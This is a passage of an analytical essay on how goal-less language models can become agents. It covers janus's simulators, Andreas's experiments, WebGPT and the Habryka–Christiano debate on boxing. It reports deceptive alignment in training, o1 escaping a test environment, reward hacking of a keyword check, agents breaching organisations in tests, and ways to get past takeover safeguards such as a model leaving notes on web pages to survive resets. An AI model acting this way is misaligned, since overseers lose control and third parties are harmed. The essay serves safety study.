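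Veedrac's answer to such failures is that the system has many branches. Suppose that each step works nine times out of ten and a branch needs ten steps (the numbers are invented). One branch then succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). With 20 branches, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99.9%, provided the branches fail independently. If they all inherit the same wrong command, they all fail together.

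The least certain step is the process improving itself. The original script has a goal, calls to the model and a way to run code, but it does not feed the results back. Feedback is one of the four parts of an agent loop, and the model has to add it before the system can learn from its mistakes. Veedrac still called the original script an agent because it had a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it.

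One commenter stopped believing the story when the model notices that it is part of a badly coordinated agent, because the model had no conception of itself. The reply was that the model doesn't need one. If a prompt contains a description of a system of many programs and a question about what would help that system, a competent continuation will include ways to coordinate the programs. Another reader asked how one branch could shut down the others. Veedrac explained that the branches run on the same computer with the same permissions, so any of them can stop the rest. These answers show that each event is possible, but they give little idea of how likely the whole sequence is.

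Researchers have since tried to automate this kind of improvement. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) proposed treating an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control flow around the model, as code that another agent could improve. *Dogfooding the workflow*, a blog post by the company Orfloat, describes an arrangement closer to the story. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, writes a script that another program runs to direct many more agents. Orfloat reported that this process found a fix its staff should have caught months earlier, but also nearly led to a mistake in the released product. This is one company's account of its own work, and its staff wrote the instructions and judged the results.

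Repeated calls do not guarantee improvement. Microsoft's *TokenOps*, an article about controlling the cost of agents, warns that an agent may keep retrying after a weak result until the run costs more than the task is worth. In Veedrac's story, many branches also duplicate one another's work until one introduces the database.

People who wanted language-model agents wrote the loops themselves, so the accidental route turned out to be unnecessary. Veedrac's story is more useful as a warning that restricting a model does not necessarily restrict a system that contains it.

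### Objections from readers

The harshest critic in the comments thought the essay read "more like a story than an argument". This commenter objected to the idea that agency and the power to optimise are independent, arguing that carrying out a plan requires continued thinking, so it is misleading to imagine an agent merely executing a finished plan.

Veedrac answered that the system in the story produces one action at a time, in response to what has already happened, rather than planning everything in advance. Veedrac distinguished between being able to think of a good next action and carrying it out. The critic admitted to not having read the post carefully but still thought the objection applied.

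The critic's point is persuasive for difficult projects. A repair technician, for example, often learns what is wrong by trying something, so good advice depends on the result. An agent loop can provide that information to a model without goals. Veedrac's distinction therefore still holds, but the loop matters more than the title suggests, because the model's ability would be much less useful without feedback.

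Another reader questioned whether highly optimised answers are usually dangerous, since an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood is only a number on paper. Veedrac agreed that this answer was harmless, and gave the example of a dumpling that weighs exactly one kilogram. But a measurement leaves little room for different solutions. A request for the fastest possible baseball leaves much more, and a fast enough ball would be catastrophic. By this reasoning, the danger depends on how much freedom a request allows, so narrow requests are a partial safeguard.

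A third commenter challenged the reassuring argument's account of memory, saying that a model can write part of a plan into its text and use it when predicting the next words, so its planning need not end with one pass through the network. Veedrac replied that the model would also have to use this ability, and that training on ordinary text gives it hardly any reason to copy its own plans forward so that they stay in view. But Veedrac did not consider this lack of incentive a strong enough guarantee, and thought it might fail at an inconvenient time.

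Some readers thought the developer had already made a serious mistake by relying on the model's weaknesses for safety, because a larger version might not have them. Veedrac argued that size alone would not remove most of these weaknesses, because many came from how engineers had trained the model. But a different training method could remove them.

### The model and its characters

In the essay "Simulators" (September 2022), the pseudonymous writer janus offered another explanation of how a model without goals could produce goal-directed behaviour, which separates the model from the characters it imitates. According to Scott Alexander's summary, *Janus Simulators* (2023), earlier writers had argued about three kinds of AI: agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions. According to janus, GPT is none of these.

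janus compared GPT to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a person who wants to build a bridge and another who wants to blow it up, but nobody concludes that the laws want either result. Similarly, if a prompt introduces a detective, GPT writes what a detective might do, and if it introduces a thief, GPT writes what a thief might do. It can also write a scene in which both fail. janus called the model a simulator and the things it imitates simulacra.

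The characters in a model's text can plan, but they exist only while the text supports them. If the scene changes, one character disappears and another takes over. A single story can contain several characters with conflicting goals. janus concluded that a model trained for prediction can imitate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to the model's own.

janus also argued against a common compromise, in which GPT is an agent whose only goal is to predict text. Such an agent ought to write dull, repetitive text because it is easier to predict. It ought to want to improve itself, and to stop people from shutting it down. Nothing in prediction training rewards any of this. The argument gives a good reason not to expect these goals, but it cannot prove that no network would acquire them.

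After ChatGPT's release, a commenter on Veedrac's essay pointed to an example of characters within characters. A user had asked ChatGPT to imitate a computer. On the imaginary computer's version of the internet, the user found a chatbot that correctly explained what artificial intelligence was. The user then had that chatbot imitate another computer.

This view is only partly reassuring, because a simulator with no goal of its own can still produce a capable character with a harmful one, and a program can connect that character's words to an email account. The view does usefully predict that changing the prompt should often change the character's goal completely. It also weakens the first step of Veedrac's argument. Human writers make mistakes and give up, so a model that gets better at predicting them does not necessarily produce characters that are better at reaching their goals.

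### Andreas's evidence

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, made a more cautious version of this claim and gathered experiments to support it. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), he argued that a model sometimes infers some of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote its context, then uses those inferences to produce the next words. He did not claim that the model as a whole has a consistent set of beliefs.

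In his account, a writer has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I because of them and produces a text U. The model sees only U during training. To continue the text well, it has to work backwards to what the writer probably believed or wanted:

p(next words | text) = Σ p(writer | text) × p(next words | writer, text).

The sum is over the possible kinds of writer. A model will predict better if it approximates this calculation, but it need not perform it exactly.

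Andreas tested the idea with a toy encyclopedia. One kind of author believed a set of statements A, another believed a set B, and a third believed everything in both sets. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network on them without labeling the authors. When the network wrote new articles, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author and 33% with the second. The other 36% were consistent only with authors who believed both sets.

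A simple classifier could also identify the kind of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy, which is probably close to the best possible. If A and B are the same size and do not overlap, and each token is a statement, an author who believes both will draw all five statements from one set one time in 16. Such authors wrote a third of the articles, so even the best possible classifier would be wrong about one time in 48, or 2%. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average state for the first kind of author, it produced that kind of author's statements 89% of the time.

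The evidence from real text was less tidy. Andreas reviewed three earlier studies:

- **Intentions.** Radford and colleagues had trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews in 2017. A single one of its 4,096 internal units indicated whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.
- **Beliefs.** Li and colleagues studied models that read text adventures and laboratory instructions in 2021. They could recover facts about objects from the models' internal states with up to 97% accuracy. When they edited a full beaker to be empty, the model never wrote an instruction to pour it out.
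- **Desires.** Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3 on questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. It gave truthful answers about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, and 58% with a prompt describing a "Professor Smith" who answered after careful thought. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, the figure fell below 20%.

The experiments on intentions and beliefs provide the strongest evidence, because the researchers changed something inside the network and then saw the text change. The evidence on desires comes only from changing the prompt. It shows that describing a goal affects the answers but does not identify a goal inside the model.

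Results on the same questions reveal the weakest part of Veedrac's argument. With the ordinary prompt, larger models were more likely than smaller ones to give false answers, because they were better at predicting text that contained popular mistakes. Better prediction therefore does not automatically produce more effective answers, and a model might keep recommending an online shop for paperclips however large it became. Veedrac's model avoided this problem partly because its prompt described a smart and helpful assistant. Lin and colleagues similarly used a prompt describing a careful professor, but the model still answered wrongly 42% of the time.

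Andreas described an odder failure. Given a sentence about someone who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, GPT-3 added that she had always made it for them when they were a child. No writer with consistent beliefs would say both. He also noted that models had trouble with negation, that the experiments covered narrow tasks in English, and that a context of a few thousand tokens was too small to hold everything a person believes and wants.

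Andreas considered these models a good starting point for building agents, but thought they still lacked long-term memory and reliable planning. Like Byrnes, he saw the fixed amount of computation behind each word as a limit. Writing out intermediate reasoning helps, but it takes up space that the model needs for the description of the agent it is imitating. He also warned that users could make a model imitate people with malicious intentions, and that better control over the model's goals might make this easier.

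### Goals inside the network

Veedrac, janus and Andreas explained how a model with no lasting goal of its own could produce goal-directed behaviour. Evan Hubinger and his colleagues had described a different danger in a 2019 paper on learned optimization. Training might produce a network that searches for ways to achieve an internal goal, and this goal might differ from the one the designers used in training.

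The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected animals for passing on their genes. People care about food, friends and children rather than about spreading their genes. Likewise, training can select a network because it scores well without giving it the goal of scoring well. The difference between the network's goal and its designers' goal may remain hidden until the network encounters a situation in which the two require different actions.

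In the most worrying case, the network understands that it is in training and behaves well so that training will not change its goal. Once the threat of modification has passed, it pursues that goal openly. This requires a goal that lasts through training, some understanding of the training process, and an expectation that training will end.

One worry about GPT is that it might only appear to be a neutral predictor. It has no memory between calls, but a goal could still be stored in its parameters, which stay the same. Prediction training makes such a hidden goal less likely, because it scores every word and parameters that serve an unrelated goal don't improve the model's predictions. However, training also rewards the model for predicting people who plan, so it may have to learn something about planning.

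Even Yudkowsky said it was not clear that a future GPT-5, trained on human text and then on human judgments of its answers, would ever learn the deep patterns behind scientific and engineering ability. Veedrac quoted this passage in the comments on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, and had designed the post's story to work without a planner inside the network because of this doubt. For the same reason, janus described GPT as a simulator only in cases where training had produced the predictor it was meant to produce.

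If a dangerous goal comes from the prompt, a developer can replace the prompt and control what the surrounding program can do. If the goal is in the parameters, it may survive a new prompt, so the developer has to examine the network or change its training. None of these writers had an experiment that could show which case applied to the large language models of 2022. Most experiments on the goals expressed in models' outputs came later.

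### OpenAI's alignment plan

The answer mattered to OpenAI, one of the largest laboratories. In August 2022, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out its alignment strategy in *Our approach to alignment research*. The strategy had three parts: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate other systems, and eventually training them to do alignment research.

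The plan described language models as especially suitable for the last part because they had learned a lot about human values from the internet, many research tasks involved only language or code, and the models did not need unrestricted internet access. It also said that "out of the box, they aren't independent agents", so they did not pursue their own goals in the world.

If OpenAI's AI research assistant had goals of its own, it could recommend safety methods that failed in ways it could exploit. OpenAI would then be using a system it couldn't trust to learn how to make later systems trustworthy. The plan relied on people reviewing the research as well as on the assistant lacking goals, and OpenAI expected reviewing to be much easier than producing the research. In an earlier test, people found 50% more flaws in summaries on average when they had a model's written criticism.

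The words "out of the box" limit the claim to models before further training. OpenAI planned to train these models with human feedback, and warned that they might learn to tell evaluators what the evaluators wanted to hear. The argument that language models lack goals was therefore weaker for OpenAI's assistants than for the pretrained models they were built from.

OpenAI acknowledged in its plan that the least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. In that case, researchers would have to solve much of the alignment problem before they could safely get help with it. OpenAI also admitted that it had invested too little in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, which is one way to look for hidden goals.

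One reader of Veedrac's essay wondered whether OpenAI might have human raters discourage a model from writing programs that call the model itself. The reader expected this could make the model less useful. It would also catch only code that raters recognised, and developers who wanted agents would have a reason to reward such programs instead.

### When training began to reward results

Later training removed one of the main premises of the reassuring argument. Models still begin as text predictors, but the reinforcement learning that Kokotajlo described to Collier in 2026 then rewards them for completing tasks.

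Suppose a developer trains a model on the earlier library task. The model receives a reward of 1 if the email to Dana gives the correct opening hours and 0 otherwise. When the model checks the winter notice, it earns the reward, and training makes every choice in that run more likely, including the decision to keep looking after the first page was unclear. The model is now learning from the consequences of text it wrote. If the automatic check only tests for the word "closed", the model may learn to write "closed" without opening the notice.

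A commenter had warned of this in 2022, saying that reinforcement learning on top of GPT could invalidate most of Veedrac's reassuring points. A model trained this way doesn't necessarily have a lasting goal, since it may have learned only habits that work on particular tasks. Even o1's escape from its test environment could reflect either a general drive to succeed or a narrower habit of getting round obstacles. But predicting text no longer implies that a model is harmless, so developers have to test what further training has taught it to do.

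## Giving language models access to the web

In December 2021, OpenAI gave GPT-3 a web browser. The resulting system, WebGPT, searched the live web and collected passages before answering a question. OpenAI trained it partly on people's judgements of its answers. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, later called this kind of work roughly the worst direction for AI for immediate risks. Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, thought the risk was very small and the work useful.

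Both men worried that AI might cause a catastrophe, and WebGPT began partly as a safety project. Jacob Hilton, its project lead, wanted to explore truthfulness and ways for people to oversee AI systems whose work is hard to check. Christiano was not a neutral judge of WebGPT, since Nakano and colleagues thanked him and another alignment researcher, Beth Barnes, for suggesting the project. They also thanked Leo Gao, who had published his design for a language-model agent the year before, for working on future directions.

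### How WebGPT used a browser

Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Before each action, the model received a text description of the browser that included the question, the passages saved so far, the past actions, part of the current page and the number of actions left. In one example, the question is how to train the local crows to bring gifts. The model has run a search, clicked on a page about gifts from crows, saved a quotation and returned to the search results, and it has 96 actions left.

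The model replied with a command from a short list:

| Command | What the program did |
|---|---|
| Search | Sent the model's query to Microsoft's Bing and displayed the results |
| Clicked on link | Opened a link on the current page |
| Find in page | Scrolled to the next place where certain words appeared |
| Quote | Saved a passage as a reference, if it was really on the page |
| Scrolled down, Scrolled up, Top, Back | Moved around the page or returned to the previous one |
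| End: Answer | Stopped browsing and started the answer |
| End: Nonsense, Controversial | Stopped browsing without an answer |

Any other output counted as an action but had no effect. Browsing also stopped after 100 actions, or when the saved passages reached a length limit. If the model had saved at least one passage, the program then gave it the question and the passages and prompted it to write an answer.

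The references helped the people who rated the answers, because checking whether a quoted passage supports a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true, which often takes expertise.

The model had no commands for typing into forms, logging in to accounts or entering web addresses of its own. OpenAI relied partly on this restriction when it argued that the system was safe.

### How OpenAI trained it

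GPT-3 could not use the browser at first, because its training data did not include the commands. Contractors therefore answered questions with a clickable version of the same browser, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 of these demonstrations to predict the commands the contractors chose.

People also compared pairs of answers that models had written, about 21,500 pairs in all. OpenAI used around 16,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer A a score r(A). The scores predict which of two answers a person will prefer:

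p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time.

OpenAI used these scores in two ways. In rejection sampling, which does not change the model's parameters, the model answered the same question several times, browsing afresh for each answer, and the program kept the answer with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score served as the reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the behaviour the model had copied from people.

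Rejection sampling worked better than reinforcement learning. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the model trained only on demonstrations 68% of the time. They preferred answers from the model with reinforcement learning to that same baseline 58% of the time. Combining the methods gave little further benefit, so Nakano and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of the three models they evaluated most closely.

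Evaluators preferred answers from the best of those models to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, counting ties as half. The demonstrators were contractors with a browser, not specialists, so this result does not show expert ability. Evaluators preferred the model's answers to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time, after the researchers had removed the model's references to make the comparison fairer. On the misleading questions that Lin and colleagues had used to test GPT-3, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative.

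In one of its stranger mistakes, WebGPT answered a question about dreams and wishes by saying, with a citation, that people could make a wish come true by the power of thought. Nakano and colleagues warned that references could make such errors look more authoritative. They also saw early signs that the model accepted the assumptions in questions. They expected more capable models to pick sources that raters would find convincing, even if those sources misrepresented the evidence.

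### Why OpenAI thought the risk was very low

Nakano and colleagues briefly considered a version of WebGPT that could fill in forms. It might edit a Wikipedia article and then cite the article as a reliable source. They thought reinforcement learning would probably encourage this if the model ever happened to try it, even if no human demonstrator had done so.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose one browsing session in 1,000 includes such an edit, and the edit earns a better score. If each round of reinforcement learning doubles the odds of an edit, ten rounds multiply them by 1,024, and about half of all sessions then include one. (This ignores the penalty for moving away from human behaviour, which would slow the change.)

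Rejection sampling doesn't change the model's behavior, but it does not remove the problem. If each session has a 0.1% chance of containing an edit, the chance that at least one of the 64 sessions for a question contains one is about 6% (1 − 0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 0.06). The program will choose that session's answer if it scores highest, but the false sentence stays on Wikipedia whichever answer the program chooses.

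Nakano and colleagues considered the risk from WebGPT very low because it could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links. They accepted that a capable enough system might get around these limits, citing Max Harms's novel *Crystal Society*, but thought WebGPT was far too weak to do so. They took the danger from much more capable models seriously, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They wrote that the burden of proving a model safe enough for web access, even during training, should grow as models improved. They suggested tripwire tests to catch a model early if it tries to exploit its situation.

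This principle is good but hard to apply. Nakano and colleagues did not say how capable a model would have to be before the burden of proof increased, what evidence would meet it, or who would judge that evidence. A laboratory could therefore accept the principle and still connect each new model to the web.

In its announcement of WebGPT, OpenAI acknowledged that following a link can have side effects. Based on its experience with GPT-3, it did not think the model was anywhere near capable enough to exploit these side effects dangerously. It said the risks would grow as models became more capable and that it was working on internal safeguards, which it did not describe.

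### What happens when a model follows a link

After the announcement, a LessWrong user asked whether OpenAI had let GPT out of the box. One commenter replied that the only reason OpenAI had not let an AGI out of its box was that it did not have one yet. Others argued about whether GPT-3 was general enough for the question to matter.

In a more technical answer, the commenter explained that WebGPT's browser could only send requests that read information, which by the web's own standards should do nothing worse than waste bandwidth. A browser normally opens a page with a request of this kind, called a GET request. Other kinds, such as POST and DELETE, are for changing something.

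Many websites ignore the standards. Browsers used to save time by fetching links before anyone clicked on them. According to the commenter, they cut back on this because too many users found that it had logged them out, deleted files or banned people.

Suppose the owner of a small website makes a link labelled "remove old crow photos" and forgets to protect it with a password. A person would probably notice what the link does. A model collecting passages about crows might follow it because the label mentions crows, and delete the photos. This could happen even if the model had no harmful goal and followed all of its browser's rules.

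Such accidents were unlikely to be serious with WebGPT, because most links that change things work only for logged-in users, and WebGPT could not log in. But a laboratory cannot guarantee read-only access just by restricting its own software, because whether following a link changes anything also depends on how other people have built their websites.

Another participant concluded more broadly from the thread that the organisations likely to develop AGI do not practise boxing. Someone replied that admitting this would mean admitting that tools tend to become agents, as Gwern had argued.

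### Hilton's defence

Hilton had explained his reasons for the project and replied to the worry about boxing before Habryka criticised the project. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton (2022) proposed building language models that rarely state "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the model should have been able to recognise this. He thought this work was similar enough to the larger problem of aligning AGI to be good practice for it.

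His target for the next few years was a text assistant that would carry out reasonable text-based tasks that required no side effects in the real world. At least 99.9% of the claims it made without hedging would be free of negligent falsehoods, and 90% of AI researchers would fail to get it to produce one in ten messages.

He took seriously the objection that research like WebGPT might encourage people to let AI out of the box, but thought the case for it was weak:

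- The more capable a model is, the less access it needs to do harm. Restrictions therefore have to be severe to make a meaningful difference, and severe restrictions make research much more costly.
- Researchers should assess the risks conservatively beforehand and monitor the model. If they do, early work reveals problems while the stakes are low. It also teaches laboratories to deal with risks and sets good precedents.
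- If access turns out to be a bigger problem than expected, researchers can work on truthful AI with systems that act less.

Hilton also considered a more specific objection, that researchers' earlier habits might make things worse if AI went through a period when it could do serious damage but could not yet escape a closed test environment. He was not persuaded, but asked whether anyone had a better version of the argument. The one "bright line" that stood out to him was training models on tasks that require real-world side effects, and he thought people should consider carefully before crossing it.

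### Was WebGPT "reinforcement learning on the internet"?

In a LessWrong discussion later in 2022, Habryka quoted Hilton's reply and was not satisfied with it. He did not think connecting GPT-3 to the internet was dangerous, but he objected to the direction of the research, which he summed up as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet".

He thought this kind of training strongly rewards agency. A model that gets credit for a good result after dozens of steps can learn to plan those steps, persist when one fails, and influence the people who judge the result. He expected such training to make AI systems more strategic and to encourage deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it understands it is in training.

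He also thought the web was a bad place for such training because side effects there are permanent. In Yao and colleagues' simulated shop, researchers could undo a bad purchase by restarting the program, but nobody can reset the web. Supervision is also harder, because people who rate the final answer may not know what the model's requests did to other people's computers.

Habryka's description fits only part of the project. The models in WebGPT's main evaluation had no reinforcement learning beyond whatever had gone into GPT-3, though their answers were selected using the reward model. In the version trained with reinforcement learning, each browsing session was followed by 15 extra rounds in which the model only wrote an answer from the references it had already found. These rounds were added to save data, but as a result most rounds involved no browsing.

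Christiano pointed out that the reward came from people's evaluations of answers or browsing, not from distant effects on the world that nobody could follow. This is importantly different from rewarding an agent for something like making money online. But it does not remove the worry about manipulation, since a model can earn a better evaluation by misleading the evaluator. The model's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed was already a mild example of this.

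Habryka thought that WebGPT pushed the field towards systems that were much harder to align. Christiano replied that Habryka was presumably comparing it with models trained only to predict text. He argued that those models would have to be far more intelligent than models trained with human feedback to transform the economy, and he expected the extra intelligence to make deceptive alignment considerably more likely than the training would. His argument assumes that developers choose between greater intelligence and further training, but they can do both.

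### How much safety comes from limiting access

Habryka found Hilton's argument about severe restrictions hard to follow. As he understood it, Hilton was arguing that even slight access would let a capable model do great harm, so preventing harm would require severe restrictions, which developers should not bother with because they would be inconvenient. "Boxing is costly", Habryka wrote, but he thought OpenAI should set an example by doing it anyway.

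He also thought that even partial restrictions might help by making it harder for a model to build an accurate picture of the outside world or learn how to manipulate people. Another commenter argued that intelligence has more than one dimension and that boxing can control what a system knows, so it might be possible to build a system that is brilliant at its task but ignorant of most things that would help it gain power.

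This argument applied more strongly to systems that learn everything from their own experience than to language models. GPT-3 was trained on an enormous amount of web text before it got a browser, including text about how people persuade and deceive one another. Taking away the browser would stop it from looking up new facts and practising on live websites, but would not remove what it had learned.

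For a given amount of useful work, Christiano preferred a less intelligent model with more freedom to act over a more intelligent one with less. For example, a company that wants accurate answers about recent events and obscure facts can give a modest model a browser, or build a much larger model that remembers more and guesses better. Christiano thought the larger model was more dangerous, because most of the catastrophic risk came from models that optimise in ways people do not understand or that are deceptively aligned.

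He thought that an AI system intelligent enough to be dangerous with web access would very probably be dangerous without it. A laboratory that relied on keeping its AI systems isolated would be in an unstable position, because one leak could be catastrophic. It would also have to worry about connections much more powerful than a browser, since it would want AI systems to work inside the company and help build their successors.

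He compared the problem to working beside somebody who is holding a knife. He argued that people should build an AI that would not stab someone whose back was turned, and that if this is impossible, they should not build the AI. He agreed that several layers of protection are better than one, but thought that a rule against web access, like insisting on plastic knives, would offer little protection and might make people slower to recognise a dangerous system.

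Developers do not have to choose between intelligence and access, which weakens this position. Christiano's comparison is a good reason to prefer WebGPT to a much larger model without a browser only if building WebGPT means not building the larger model. If a company builds both and then connects the larger model to the web, the early work will have produced a tool for the more dangerous system.

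Habryka wanted restrictions to last through the period when AI could do serious harm but could not escape, though Hilton had doubted that this period justified much concern. Habryka's position also has a gap, because nobody in the exchange estimated how long the period would last. Web restrictions could prevent many accidents if it lasted for years, but if it lasted only weeks, they would matter much less than whether the AI systems were aligned.

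### Learning from small failures

Christiano agreed with Hilton that early failures would be useful. If a successor to WebGPT earned a high score without doing what its designers wanted, researchers would have a concrete example to study and show others. He thought this benefit alone outweighed the harm, although he did not consider it the main reason for the work.

Habryka accepted that finding risky behaviour early was generally a good idea, but he wanted strong safeguards and a clear message that this kind of research should soon stop. He did not think the WebGPT work had conveyed that message. Nakano and colleagues had written that the burden of proof should rise with capability, which is weaker than telling others to stop.

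Christiano then said his view would be very different if WebGPT were responsible for more than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Habryka was surprised that anyone would put the share below that. He estimated that the project took up 4% to 5% of OpenAI's research staff and was close to commercial use, so 1% seemed to him a more reasonable starting point, even for someone who did not find the research direction especially risky.

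The figures differed partly because Christiano was counting only direct risks, which he thought came overwhelmingly from training more intelligent models and releasing AI that people might use in unforeseen ways. If he included indirect risks, such as helping OpenAI raise money and succeed, he would move towards Habryka's method of looking at a project's share of the company's activities. Neither man based his figure on a measurement or explained how to check it.

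Christiano also said in the thread that he had talked with the WebGPT team early on, when its members were wondering whether the risks were significant, and had told them that the case for worrying was very weak. When asked to clarify, he described informal discussions about the risk but said he could not remember which had taken place before the paper came out. He thought better arguments against the project would probably have stopped it, partly because Hilton was involved, but he feared that OpenAI was fairly likely to do risky things in other cases despite good arguments against them.

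### Whether other laboratories would copy it

Habryka guessed that most of WebGPT's effect would come from other people pursuing the same direction. He thought that browsing agents could make AI much more profitable, and so bring dangerous systems closer. He gave no data, but his impression was that the average OpenAI researcher had shortened the time until advanced AI about ten times as much as the average DeepMind researcher, and about 100 times as much as researchers at most other AI organisations.

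Christiano thought that nearly all of the acceleration came from larger models and from products that attracted money and publicity. He also considered it neither desirable nor sustainable to leave powerful AI unused. Yet he thought imitation was the best argument against WebGPT. He considered the project an impressive use of AI that might increase interest in the field. He could imagine this making its publication harmful on balance, though that was not his own view.

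Another participant reported that Facebook's AI lab had published a language model with search engine access six months before WebGPT. This person found the idea of connecting language models to the internet terrifying, but thought OpenAI was less likely to have accelerated progress if it was following others.

Facebook's system took a conversation, wrote a search query and used the documents it received in its reply. A sceptic in the thread thought this was much less risky than WebGPT, which could decide to search again, open a link or look elsewhere on a page. Someone else replied that it hardly mattered whether a separate network wrote the query, because the system as a whole would still have feedback loops once it trained on its earlier conversations.

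Nakano and colleagues also mention research from 2017 and 2018 that used human demonstrations and reinforcement learning to control web browsers for other tasks, so the idea was older than either company's language model. WebGPT added a model that could already read and write well, which made the browser far more useful.

Later events support Habryka's prediction that this direction would become popular, but not necessarily his claim about why. Gao had described a language-model agent with web access before WebGPT existed, and ReAct soon showed that a few examples in a prompt could be enough to run an agent loop. Somebody would probably have connected a good language model to a browser without OpenAI's example, though perhaps later.

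### Did laboratories rely on boxing?

Hilton had cited a period of dangerous but containable AI in one of several arguments. Habryka thought that much of the field's alignment work depended on such a period. As he understood the plans at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, researchers would keep imperfectly aligned AI systems boxed and use them to help with alignment research. If so, these laboratories were making it normal to remove a safeguard they planned to rely on.

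One commenter said this was wildly wrong. The commenter had trouble naming anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who was interested in extensive boxing, though they admitted to not knowing people there very well, and knew of only a small minority at DeepMind. They suggested that Habryka might be hearing about training methods he considered hopeless and assuming that their supporters were relying on boxing, when the supporters actually expected the methods to work.

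Habryka answered by quoting OpenAI's August 2022 alignment plan, in which the company said its AI research assistants would not need unrestricted internet access. He read this as a plan to limit what the assistants could do to the world. The other commenter read it as a plan to keep a model off the internet during training so that it would turn out aligned, and perhaps connect it afterwards. The short passage supports either reading. The difference matters because restricting access during use means containing a finished model that may be trying to escape, rather than protecting people from one still in training.

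Habryka also recalled conversations in which Carl Shulman, a researcher who had thought about how to prevent an AI takeover, compared a takeover to a violent revolution. In Habryka's account, Shulman hoped to make a takeover difficult by having AI systems compete and report on one another, giving them few resources, and resetting them regularly so that they could not build up a long memory.

Direct access to the web threatens this last protection, because a model that can write to a public web page can leave a note there and read it after a reset. Other copies of the model can read it too, so the page can serve as both a memory and a way for copies to communicate. WebGPT could not write to pages, which is another reason the ability to submit a form was an important step.

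Christiano answered that the main obstacle to an AI uprising in such schemes would be all the other AI systems that the rebelling ones would have to deal with, rather than a secure box. He also thought most laboratories hoped to build AI systems that could greatly improve the situation before anybody built ones powerful enough to defeat everyone.

At the end of the exchange, Habryka saw a box as a protection that laboratories were already relying on, whether or not they admitted it. Christiano saw it as a small extra protection that could distract people from making safe systems. He said he might change his mind about web restrictions if he saw a better argument for them, and he suspected that he and Habryka mainly disagreed about how useful such restrictions were.

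### From reading the web to using it

Adept's ACT-1, which came out in September 2022, ran as a Chrome extension. Unlike WebGPT, it could type into web pages. In Adept's demonstrations, it searched for a house within a family's budget and recorded a sales call in Salesforce, a program for managing customers. Adept wrote that such a Salesforce task could normally take ten or more clicks.

Searching for a house is close to WebGPT's work, since the result is information for a person to read. Hilton had recommended particular care with tasks whose purpose is a side effect, and recording a sales call on a live account is one of these because it is meant to change a company's records. The change in software was small, but an error could now remain in a database after the user had closed the browser.

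For safety, Adept planned to centre its work on human feedback and judge its models by how well they satisfied users. To limit misuse, it planned to combine machine-learning techniques with a careful, gradual release. These measures are reasonable protections against models that misunderstand requests and users with bad intentions. They protect less against a model that learns to look successful, because a satisfied user may not have noticed what went wrong.

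In the WebGPT discussion, Habryka said that Adept seemed to be taking a somewhat similar approach, and that it might be the only other company training AI so directly on access to the internet. His comment shows that safety researchers had noticed the move from looking things up to acting on websites before ChatGPT made language models famous.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and OpenAI found that agents in one of its tests had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These cases support Habryka's premise that agents can cause real side effects before release, and they show that the low-stakes period Hilton relied on does not last indefinitely. The agents were far more capable than WebGPT, which fits Christiano's premise that capability drives the risk. But the cases also make it harder to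 dismiss limits on network access as a minor protection.

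## Reasoning in plain language as a safety advantage

In the argument about WebGPT, Christiano preferred a modest model with more freedom to act over a more intelligent model with less. He had earlier developed iterated amplification, a method for answering difficult questions with many calls to a modest model. The calls in such a system pass each other text that people can read. For this reason, some safety researchers welcomed systems built from many language-model calls, even though some of these systems were agents.

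### Splitting a question among copies of a model

Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei described the method in a 2018 paper, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They wanted to train AI systems for tasks that people can neither do themselves nor judge reliably. The method repeats four steps:

1. A person receives a hard question and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions, and may split them further.
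3. The person combines the answers.
4. Engineers train the model to produce the combined answer directly, and the improved model supplies the copies for the next round.

For example, suppose a village committee asks whether replacing its hall's oil heating with a heat pump would pay for itself within ten years. All the numbers are invented.

| Question for one copy of the model | Answer |
|---|---|
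| What does the hall spend on oil each year? | £4,000 |
| What would the electricity for a heat pump cost each year? | £2,500 |
| What would it cost to install the pump? | £18,000 |

The copy with the electricity question splits it again. The hall needs 30,000 kilowatt-hours of heat a year, and the pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity, so it would use 10,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At 25 pence per kilowatt-hour, that would cost £2,500 a year. The person then combines the answers. The pump would save £1,500 a year, or £15,000 in ten years, which is less than the cost of installing it, so the answer is no.

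A committee member who doubts this can check each answer separately. But suppose the government pays £6,000 towards heat pumps and nobody asked about grants. The committee would then pay only £12,000, and the right answer would be yes. Every copy answered its own question correctly. The mistake was in how the person split the question, so somebody who checked only the answers would miss it.

Small errors also add up. Suppose an answer depends on 30 smaller answers, each with an independent 98% chance of being right. If a single error spoils the result, the final answer is right only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55).
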